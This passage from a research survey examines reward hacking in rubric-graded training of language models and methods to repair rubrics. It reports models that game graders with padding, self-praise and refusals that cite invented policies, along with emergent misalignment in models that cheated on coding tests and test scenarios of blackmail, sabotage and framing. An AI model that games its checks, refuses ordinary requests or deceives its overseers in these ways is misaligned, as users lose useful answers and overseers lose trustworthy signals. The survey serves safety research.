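| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.990 | 0.910 |
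| Approaching 0 | No limit | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0.900 |

The mistake hardly matters when $\beta$ is 0.1, because although the trained model already draws 63% of its answers from the proxy's top tenth, even the worst of these are good. The win rate peaks at about 0.925 when $\beta$ is near 0.04, then declines as $\beta$ falls further and training concentrates on the answers that the proxy wrongly ranks first. Reversing the bottom tenth instead would change the win rate at $\beta = 0.1$ by only about a millionth, because training gives those answers almost no weight.

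Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among the best answers, but the formula gives weight to answers with the highest *proxy* reward, which may not be good ones. If the proxy gave its top scores to the worst 1% of answers, the win rate would approach zero. That case is closer to what Liu and colleagues found, where useless refusals with invented policies scored near the maximum. Reversing the top tenth doesn't push the win rate below 0.89 at any of these settings, so that kind of error can't explain why Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the untrained medical model.

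The theorem also assumes that answers of different quality never tie, but rubrics often produce ties. In one of the paper's medical examples, a girl has pain near the inner corner of her eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose a dangerous clot behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. Only one says that she needs an urgent scan to confirm the clot, and the rubric has no criterion for that.

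To fix this, the researchers write new criteria from such pairs. They give a language model the current rubric and the two highest-scoring answers, and ask it to revise the rubric so that it distinguishes the two answers. After revision, the answer that mentions the scan scored 25 out of 27 and the other scored 22. They repeat the process with new pairs, which in the fullest version come from 16 leading models.

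To measure the effect, they compared the preferences each rubric produced with those of GPT-4.1, on pairs of strong answers and pairs of weak ones. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics. The table gives the results of this training on medical questions.

| Rubrics | Agreement on strong pairs | Agreement on weak pairs | Win rate in medicine | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
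| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Revised with one strong pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Revised with four strong pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Revised with four strong, varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a finished model from the same family. The researchers counted ties as errors, so agreement of 40.3% doesn't mean that the initial rubrics did worse than guessing. If 40% of the pairs had tied, the rubrics would have been right on about two thirds of the rest. Even after revision, the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the strong pairs. The last two rows fit the theory imperfectly, since the rubrics with the best training results didn't have the highest agreement on strong pairs.

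Revising the rubrics delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. In longer runs on medical and financial questions, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early, then declined quickly in both win rate and benchmark score. Models trained on the most thoroughly revised rubrics kept their gains for much longer but eventually declined too. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, a deliberate choice that removes disagreement between writer and judge. The win rates therefore show how well a rubric captured GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are a more independent check because they are based on physicians' rubrics.

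### A direct comparison

An appendix to *Chasing the Tail* compares rubrics with learned preference reward models on medical prompts, using the same training algorithm and settings. The researchers had the starting model write two answers to each prompt, asked GPT-4.1 which was better, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on GPT-4.1's choices. Training against this reward model gave a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 21.7% for the initial rubrics. On HealthBench the two scored almost equally, at 30.4% and 30.0%. The most thoroughly revised rubrics beat the reward model on both measures.

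In this experiment, the rubric's advantage over a learned reward model came from revising it with strong answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried training the reward model on strong answers. When they used only pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the win rate fell to 22.4%. When they combined these pairs with the original ones, the win rate rose to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score did not improve. They suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's answers, which raised the win rate under the GPT-4.1 judge without improving the medical content. A rubric is less vulnerable to this because a criterion about urgent scans applies in the same way to any model's answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have successfully trained reward models on answers from stronger models, with as many as 20 million examples.

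The comparison isn't quite equal. GPT-4.1-mini, which graded answers against the rubrics, is probably much more capable than the reward model. The best rubrics also drew on answers from 16 models, while the reward model used answers from at most two. Identical settings don't guarantee that the two trained models moved equally far from their starting point. The appendix gives one result per reward, not a curve, so it doesn't show which reward would fail first under heavier optimization.

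### Point by point

**Source of the error.** In Gao and colleagues' design, the gold labels are correct by definition, so their curves measure only estimation error. They note that the design leaves out a second source of error, the gap between the answers labelers choose and what people really want. A rubric that omits something important has this second kind of error, a specification error. Both kinds have been measured separately. Gao and colleagues' gold score falls even with perfect labels, and Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model got worse by the panel's judgment while meeting more of the criteria. The claim that estimation error dominates in learned reward models and specification error dominates in rubrics is a loose argument rather than a measured result. Human rankings can contain specification errors too, as when Bai and colleagues' raters favored evasive answers because their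 instructions asked only for the less harmful one.

Measurements show that more data helps learned reward models, but slowly. When Mu and colleagues cut their human safety data to 518 answers, the chatbot became somewhat worse at both avoiding harm and answering safe requests. For rubrics, *Chasing the Tail* measured a benefit from more pairs of strong answers, because each pair can expose a missing criterion. Training on more prompts without adding the missing criterion should not help, since the reward would still ignore that quality. This last point is argued rather than measured, but it follows almost directly from the definition of an incomplete rubric.

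**Bounded scores and ties.** A learned reward model's score usually has no maximum, though developers could cap it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$. A normalized rubric score stops at 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the largest possible difference, one point, multiplies the odds between two answers by about 22,000, whereas a three-point difference in a learned score would multiply them by about ten trillion. The ceiling could limit gaming, because a model that already has full marks gains nothing by exaggerating. But when a padded answer and a good one both have full marks, the reward doesn't distinguish them, so quality can drift. Researchers have measured ties in rubric training, but whether the ceiling reduces gaming overall is still a matter of argument.

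**How easy the exploit is to see.** *CDRRM* (2026), which describes a way of generating rubrics, argues that an opaque preference score predisposes a model to reward hacking, while a rubric gives a transparent evaluation. It doesn't test whether transparency reduces gaming. A rubric's separate verdicts do make some analyses possible. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, sorted wrongly credited criteria in medicine and science into three kinds of mistake. With a learned reward model, researchers have to look for patterns in the answers, as Eisenstein and colleagues did when they counted lists, though those patterns were easy enough to see. Verdicts also don't record faults that the rubric leaves out, so padding is no more visible in a list of passed criteria than in a single score.

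Mu and colleagues report from experience that rules are faster to repair than human data. But they give no timings, and their worst problem with human data had a simple solution that needed no new rankings from annotators. Rewording instructions doesn't always work, either. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the grader's instructions to target invented policies, the grader still accepted those policies.

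Developers can give a model written rules by putting a rubric in the prompt or training the model to recall a safety specification. Nobody can write out what a learned reward model rewards, so the model being trained has to discover it from scores. A model that knows the rules might follow them better, or it might find the omissions sooner. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves could stop holding once models became capable of deliberately manipulating a reward, which the models they studied were not. Written rules would probably make such manipulation easier, but this is an argument rather than a finding, and a capable model could also guess what human raters tend to like. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained medical model scored much higher with the rubric in view, so knowing the rules clearly changes the answers. Because the panel graded both sets of answers with that same rubric,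 we can't tell from the difference whether the answers were better in other ways.

### Where the two overlap

The two problems differ most when one involves a preference model trained on human judgments and the other a perfect grader applying an incomplete rubric, but real systems rarely match either description. Every automatic grader of written rules is a learned model, and writing the rules down doesn't remove its weaknesses. Liu and colleagues gave their non-reasoning grader a rubric for each instruction, and the chat models still learned to game the grader.

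Some reward models also fall between the two types. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines an overall preference score with separate learned scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Like a rubric, this makes it harder for an answer to get a high score through one quality alone, but the scores come from rated examples, not written criteria. On general prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data, averaging two separately trained models, one for each kind of score, kept the gold score rising during reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the average did worse than a plain preference model because the model of separate qualities had less data and was weaker. Training one model to produce both kinds of score worked best in both tests.

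Other systems combine written rules with a learned reward model. A chatbot trained with Rule Based Rewards can overoptimize the learned part of its reward while exploiting errors in the rule-graded part. Constitutional AI distills written principles into a reward model, so both kinds of error can occur there too. Bai and colleagues' remedies for stock reassurance included rewording the principles, which addresses a specification error, and softening the labels, which addresses an estimation error.

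## Which repairs reduce gaming, and what do they cost?

Developers can repair a rubric before training, add criteria during training, or keep the rubric and change which criteria count at each step. Researchers have tried all three since 2025, mainly with general, medical and science rubrics. They report better answers in most cases, but only the work on random scoring tracked gaming throughout training. Developers can combine each repair with the methods described earlier, which are stronger graders, vetoes and revisions based on strong answers.

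### Attacking the rubric before training

The easiest repair is to ask for a better rubric. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested this repair with questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

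For 45 of the hardest questions, the researchers had language models write rubrics and then had Claude Opus 5 write answers to exploit them. They counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one prepared in advance. They then told the rubric writers to reward faithful handling of the evidence. The share of exploited rubrics fell from 36% to 22% when Opus 5 wrote them, from 42% to 36% when GPT-5.6 Sol did, and from 67% to 49% when Sonnet 5 did. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 is hard to attribute to chance, and only barely. The researchers didn't check whether the instruction led to rubrics that reward answers that refuse too readily.

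In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use attacks like these to repair the rubric. Their method, RubricArmor, has a language model write a rubric and then try to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. A separate grader checks that the answer gets full marks. A quality judge, which sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, a repair agent revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing agent finds the change justified. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row bring no change.

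In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, so the answer got full marks, and the revised rubric checks the continent too. But that criterion won't catch an answer that puts Paris on the Danube. RubricArmor repairs the faults that its attacker finds, and a model in training may find others. The same language model plays every role except the grader, so if it doesn't recognize a fault, it probably won't exploit it as the attacker or confirm it as the judge.

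The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt ranked 70.1% of the pairs correctly on average, compared with 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so extra criteria don't explain the gain. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing a complete answer.

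On the one safety set among the nine, RubricArmor raised accuracy from 89.9% to 91.6%, while describing faults without testing them lowered it to 88.2%, and the *Chasing the Tail* method lowered it to 88.4%. A revision method that helps on most subjects can therefore make safety judgments slightly worse. All these figures come from fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show what a model would learn from the rubrics.

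The researchers also trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 general chat prompts. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The smallest model's win rate rose from 15.6% before training to 18.2% with directly written rubrics and 24.3% with RubricArmor. The strongest model's rose from 40.0% to 41.7% and 42.4%, respectively. The researchers call results like these indirect evidence of less gaming. They did not track the training reward against an independent measure of quality, so RubricArmor's rubrics may have been better guides from the start.

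RubricArmor mainly addresses incomplete rubrics, but clearer criteria may also reduce grader error. On two of the three benchmark groups, the relative improvement was largest with the weakest grader. The method requires several model calls per round for every prompt, though developers do this only once, before training. The quality judge's mistakes can also become new criteria in the rubric.

### Adding criteria during training

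A model may develop faults during training that nobody anticipated. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore extend the rubric at every training step. For each prompt, they take eight answers from the current model and eight from a comparison model, either the starting model or the model from the previous step. Another language model compares the answers in pairs and writes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. After duplicates are merged, this adds about eight criteria to a rubric that starts with about 10 for a general prompt or 18 for an expert science prompt.

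The researchers give a mathematical reason to expect this to help. Suppose that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which training would move the model if it used the true quality, and $g_R$ the direction in which the rubric moves it. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\,\|w_I\|_1$$

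where the square root measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to changes in its parameters, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Each missing criterion that the method finds lowers this limit on the error. However, the argument assumes that the grader makes no mistakes and that each new criterion is part of true quality. A criterion that rewards something worthless adds an error of its own.

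Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts with human-written rubrics and compared several ways of extending the rubrics. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval.

| Training reward | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With the same general requirements added to every prompt | 44.4% | 30.3% |
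| With criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| With online criteria, compared with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With online criteria, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Training on human-written rubrics raised the plain win rate by 16 points but did not improve the length-adjusted rate, so much of the apparent gain may have come from padding. Online criteria raised the plain rate by 24 or 25 points and the length-adjusted rate by two or three. This suggests that online criteria made answers somewhat better but did not remove the reward for length. In separate training on expert science prompts, accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test was 38.1% with online criteria and 36.2% with human-written rubrics.

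The new criteria may explain why longer answers were still rewarded. The researchers instructed the comparing model to look for gaming, but when they sorted the rubric changes by theme, only 7.7% fell under holistic evaluation and anti-gaming. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the method added 13 criteria. One was for conciseness, while others were for including reaction yields, purification, monitoring procedures, an alternative route, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up. Most of these are presence criteria, which a model can satisfy by writing more.

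The extra comparisons also cost money. *EvoRubrics* (2026) reports 32 calls to an outside model per training step with fixed rubrics, 40 with online elicitation, and about 80 with the rival method it proposes, which trains a rubric writer alongside the model. The overhead was probably larger in Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, which added eight comparisons and a merging step to the grading of 16 answers per prompt.

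Later systems try to control how rubrics grow. *AMARIS* (2026) combines a fixed set of core criteria with an adjustable set, caps the total reward, and tells the model that updates the rubric to keep it as short as possible. In its instructions, *AMARIS* also asks for lessons learned and gives the example of a criterion for wit that a model can game with sarcasm. *EvoRubric* (2026) also keeps its base rubrics fixed, and penalizes the criterion writer for proposing too many criteria or very long ones.

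### Writing criteria against known tricks

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler repair. During training to follow complicated instructions, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick began adding remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", so the researchers added two criteria to every rubric. The answer had to be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence had to be complete. The model earned a reward only if its answer met every criterion, including these two.

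Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, had already seen models praise their own answers in this way and had used similar vetoes.

He et al. report that their two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with a description and an example, not a count. In the example, a teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The model trained without the new criteria explained after each joke how it met the requirements, then revised a joke and printed the whole set again, more than once. The model trained with them gave five jokes and stopped, but all five involved fruit or vegetables, not about half as the teacher had asked.

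These criteria add only two questions for the grader. But someone has to notice a trick before writing a criterion against it, and the grader has to recognize the trick in new answers. Liu and colleagues' grader had a rule against answers crafted to win high scores, yet it accepted refusals based on invented policies. Fine-tuning on human judgments also improved He and colleagues' grader, raising its agreement with people (measured by F1) from 0.515 to 0.728. Their overall gain of 6.7 points on their own benchmark therefore can't be credited to the two criteria alone.

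### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Shan and Shao liken the exploitation of rubrics to overfitting, with the model fitting too closely to one imperfect estimate of quality. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. In ordinary dropout, developers switch off random parts of a neural network at each training step so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. Rubric Dropout switches off a random share of the criteria instead. The reward is still a normalized weighted score, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but both the points earned and the total weight include only the criteria kept at that step. All 16 answers to a prompt are graded on the same criteria so that their scores are comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the grader.

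Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by one point. One earns the whole point by meeting a single criterion with a stock phrase, while the other earns a fifth of a point on each of five criteria. If dropout gives each criterion an independent 50% chance of counting, both answers keep half a point on average. But the stock phrase earns either a full point or nothing, so its advantage has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.22 for the broader answer. Models learn more slowly from a noisy signal, so training should favor the broader improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this argument as motivation, not as an established mechanism. It suggests that dropout should do little against padding that meets many criteria at once. Dropout also can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

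The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the "proxy" grader that supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger "gold" grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to test prompts that came with different rubrics. Claude costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which makes it too expensive to grade every training answer.

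The proxy–gold gap is the difference between the two graders' scores. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the proxy grader marks as met and the gold grader rejects. The researchers pay more attention to how the two scores move than to the size of the gap, because a grader that is always too strict by the same amount would create a gap but couldn't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. In medicine without dropout, the largest model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72%.

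The table shows results for that model, which has 8 billion parameters. All figures except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Rubrics | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Later gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim fraction | Reward on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 | 40.4% | 98.0% |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 37.2% | 97.6% |
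| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 | 37.3% | 94.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 | 29.5% | 95.7% |

Gaming gets worse as training goes on, so a method that only slowed learning would also lower the gap and the overclaim fraction at any given step. To rule this out for dropout, the researchers tracked the full-rubric reward on the training prompts. It was about the same with and without dropout, although the rewards were so close to the maximum that there was little room for a difference. They also compared the models at equal levels of overclaiming. When the overclaim fraction in medicine was 40%, the gold score was 31.3% with dropout and 28.5% without. Dropout also kept its advantage when they extended training to two passes through the data.

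Even with dropout, the gold score fell. In science it dropped 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping at the peak would have helped more, since the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, about ten points above the later average with dropout. Developers who can run occasional checks with a strong grader, or use a signal such as the self-internalization gap, might therefore do better to stop early. Dropout is most useful when they can't tell where the peak is or need to keep training for other reasons.

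Some of the gains may also be chance, since the researchers ran most settings only once. They trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. Its later gold score averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only one run showed a gain. The larger medical model's two-point gain could also be chance, but the seven-point gain in science is less likely to be.

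Dropping too much of the rubric hurts performance. At 60% dropout, the larger medical model's later gold score was 27.7%, slightly lower than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward clear organization, and training drops each with 50% probability, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. The researchers also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. In their main comparisons, this raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, in an earlier pair of runs with the 4-billion-parameter medical model, dropping criteria separately did better, 26.2% versus 25.1%.

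### Using these repairs on safety rules

None of these experiments trained a model on a written safety policy. RubricArmor's evidence on safety comes from fixed pairs of answers. Rezaei and colleagues selected their general prompts to be safe. The benchmark from He and colleagues includes some safety instructions, but they give no separate results for those instructions.

*RUBAS* trained AI agents on safety rubrics. For 200 training examples, it compared rubrics written by language models with versions that people had revised. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that people mostly corrected criteria that were too permissive or too vague. But it compared only the scores that the two versions gave to the same outputs, not how a model behaved after training on each version.

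Rubric Dropout would need a change before use on safety rules. If the criterion against disallowed content counts at only half the training steps, an answer with dangerous instructions could score highest in its group during the other half. The criterion keeps its relative weight on average, but it no longer applies to every answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must never be dropped, though they haven't tested this.

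RubricArmor's attacker would have to write harmful answers that a safety rubric fails to catch, which many commercial models might refuse to do. The attacker could more easily write a needless refusal that breaks none of the rubric's prohibitions. The repair agent would then have to add a criterion requiring a helpful answer, because a rubric that contains only prohibitions has no such criterion.

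### When a language model judges the repair

In most of this work, another language model decides whether the repair succeeded. Models trained with RubricArmor learned from the verdicts of GPT-4.1-mini and were then judged by GPT-4.1, a larger model in the same family, so they could have picked up habits that both graders favor. GPT-4.1 can be fooled, since it gave high marks to Liu and colleagues' chat model, which refused ordinary requests by citing invented policies. Rezaei and colleagues used a judge from a different company, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for some of their win rates. Their multiple-choice test avoids the problem because it has known answers, but it is a poor measure of padding or tone.

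The gold grader in Rubric Dropout also came from a different company than the proxy grader. Comparing the direction of the two scores guards against a constant bias, but not against one that depends on how the answers are written. If Claude penalizes repetitive templates more than a doctor would, the scores it gives will fall as templates spread, even if the medical content stays the same. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also examined the answers and found that those from late in training without dropout consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, all of these answers reached the maximum length.

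Qin and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge can change the reported rate of exploitation. They kept 45 rubrics, the answers written to exploit them and the rubric scores fixed, and changed only the model that judged whether each answer was dishonest. The share of rubrics counted as exploited was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. This range of 42.3 percentage points is more than twice the largest improvement from telling rubric writers to respect the evidence.

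Using one judge throughout makes comparisons fairer, because a constant bias affects every method equally. But a repair changes the kind of answers a model writes, and a judge may detect some faults better than others. A method could appear to reduce gaming because it moves the model from tricks the judge detects to tricks the judge misses.

Human labels matched the verdicts in 38 of the 40 cases that Qin and colleagues checked, but the sample was too small to show which of the three models was most accurate. All three agreed on the 15 answers that Claude flagged, although they worked from the same written descriptions of what an honest answer could claim, so they could have made the same mistakes. An audit also found that some of the honest answers prepared in advance left out things that the descriptions require.

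## Would teaching the reasons behind the rules prevent gaming?

A model trained on a rubric learns only from its scores, however good the rubric is. Some developers therefore also want models to learn what the rules are for, so that the models behave sensibly when no rule applies or a rule gives the wrong result. Experiments from 2026 show that teaching these reasons can improve behavior in unfamiliar situations. There is much less evidence that it stops a model from gaming a flawed reward, and none of the experiments tested this with a rubric drawn from a written safety policy.

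### Narrow rules and general principles

Narrow rules are easier to grade accurately and to update, as Mu and colleagues argued. They are also easier to audit, because an outsider can check a thousand refusals for a short apology but would struggle to check them for good judgment.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, accept most of this. They add that rules make a model harder to manipulate and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. They still generally prefer to cultivate judgment, partly because rules can't anticipate every situation and partly because of how they think models generalize. Their example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A model trained to follow it even when a referral isn't in the user's interest might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself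 than meeting the needs of the person".

A rule that mentions only professional help fails to reward care for the user. If Askell and colleagues are right, it also teaches the model to care less, and the model could carry that lesson into conversations the rule doesn't cover. They present this as a risk, based on their current understanding of training, and give no measurements.

They still favor rules where mistakes could do great harm, where a model's judgment may not be robust enough, and where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Few people on either side would leave decisions about weapons of mass destruction to a model's discretion. The two sides disagree mostly about disclaimers, referrals and the wording of refusals, which is also where people usually look for gaming.

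In an early experiment, Kundu, Bai and colleagues replaced the list of principles in Constitutional AI with a single one, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity (*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, 2023). The largest models generalized from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, but more detailed principles still gave finer control over specific harms.

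According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of alignment methods, the model with the single principle detected harm better than one trained on human feedback. But a model must infer what "good for humanity" means from its training data, and any bias in its interpretation is hard to see before release. With a narrow rule, people at least know what the grader is supposed to check.

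### What developers say they want

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. When it announced the new one in January 2026, Anthropic said that models need to understand why it wants certain behavior, rather than only being told what to do. Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, so the explanations can influence what training rewards as well as what the model knows. Anthropic cautions that there is a gap between what it intends and how its models behave.

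OpenAI moved in a similar direction on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models should use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version is organized around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. It keeps firm safety boundaries but drops much of the detailed guidance on style (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

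Dropping style rules could reduce one kind of gaming, since a model can easily satisfy a rule about wording with a stock phrase. Whether it would depends on what OpenAI's graders now reward, which isn't clear from the published document. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods.

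The change may also be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. He complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations all favor the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. A narrow rule would usually handle such easy examples just as well.

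### What models learn from gaming

The constitution's argument depends on models drawing broad lessons from narrow training, and experiments on gaming provide evidence that they do. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models on examples of gaming stated evaluation criteria in harmless tasks. The models then behaved badly in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. However, they learned to game by imitating examples, whereas a model that games a rubric learns to do so through its reward.

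In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied gaming learned from a reward, using coding tests instead of rubrics. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran, and its instructions included hints about how to cheat. The researchers then checked for other misconduct, including in a scenario where an AI trading assistant could expand its role by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation. Misalignment on these checks increased only in models that had learned to cheat.

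In other runs, the researchers used a method called inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that cheating was "considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that hadn't learned to cheat. This suggests that what a model learns from gaming depends partly on what the gaming appears to mean, which is much like the assumption in the constitution. But the method limits only the wider damage and does not stop the gaming itself. Jose and Stastny also mention another group that found no measurable benefit from the method in the models that group tested.

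They then tried to teach the same idea before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that portrayed cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model came to describe cheating favorably, and kept doing so when challenged in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. A model's statements about a behavior are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from practicing it.

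The experiment used one model and one set of problems, and the cheating was blatant. Adding a stock disclaimer is much less obviously dishonest than ending a program to avoid its tests. These experiments don't show whether a model that learns to add disclaimers for credit would draw no broader lesson or would draw the one about self-protection that the constitution warns of.

### Training on reasons

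The clearest measured benefit of teaching reasons comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, the model gave in 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the model in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values in its visible response, the rate fell to about 3%.

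The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of teaching reasons, because the better examples may also have shown firmer values. To get those examples, the researchers added instructions while the model was writing and removed them before training. The best set of instructions told the model to avoid deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. Dataset size doesn't explain the gap, because the results changed little when every dataset had 8,000 examples.

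Another dataset taught the model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas. With only 3 million tokens, it worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. In the last step of preparing this data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than before training, even though the instructions for the first drafts had already encouraged responses in line with the constitution. The benefit evidently depended a great deal on the quality of the ethical discussion.

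Kutasov and colleagues compared models taught reasons with models shown only demonstrations, and trained neither group on a rubric. They say they neither claim nor believe that their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to game rewards in training that encourages gaming. They think developers would need to make the rewards themselves consistent with the constitution to reduce that risk.

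Suppose a model can answer either honestly or with a trick that a flawed rubric scores higher. Teaching it the reasons behind the rules may make the trick rarer before reinforcement learning begins, but in the formula for the ideal trained model, the reward multiplies the odds of the trick by the same factor with or without that teaching. The table shows how often the model would use the trick after training with $\beta$ at 0.1.

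| Share of tricks before reinforcement learning | Trick scores 0.5 higher | Trick scores 1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |

If good values make the trick a hundred times rarer, they nearly eliminate it when the rubric's error is moderate, but not when the error is large. They may help more than this in practice, because training can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes. In 16,000 sampled answers, a trick that the model uses 1 time in 100 would appear about 160 times, and one that it uses 1 time in 10,000 would appear only once or twice. This is an inference that fits Lyu and colleagues' results on math problems. Nobody has measured how much rarer any particular trick becomes when a model is taught the reasons behind the rules.

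Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small amount of conflicting training could override principles a model had learned. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of rules for the job. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also maximized profit. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

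The researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit over the charter and repeated the fine-tuning. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. A rubric that occasionally rewards the wrong answer could plausibly have a similar effect, though this experiment trained the model to imitate examples rather than to earn rewards.

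They also tried reinforcement learning on a different open model, using cases where both motives led to the same choice. When the model didn't reason before answering, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points, and the model ended up choosing profit in most conflicts. When it did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose profit. Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning had a modest effect. GLM-4.5-Air followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version trained without the charter documents.

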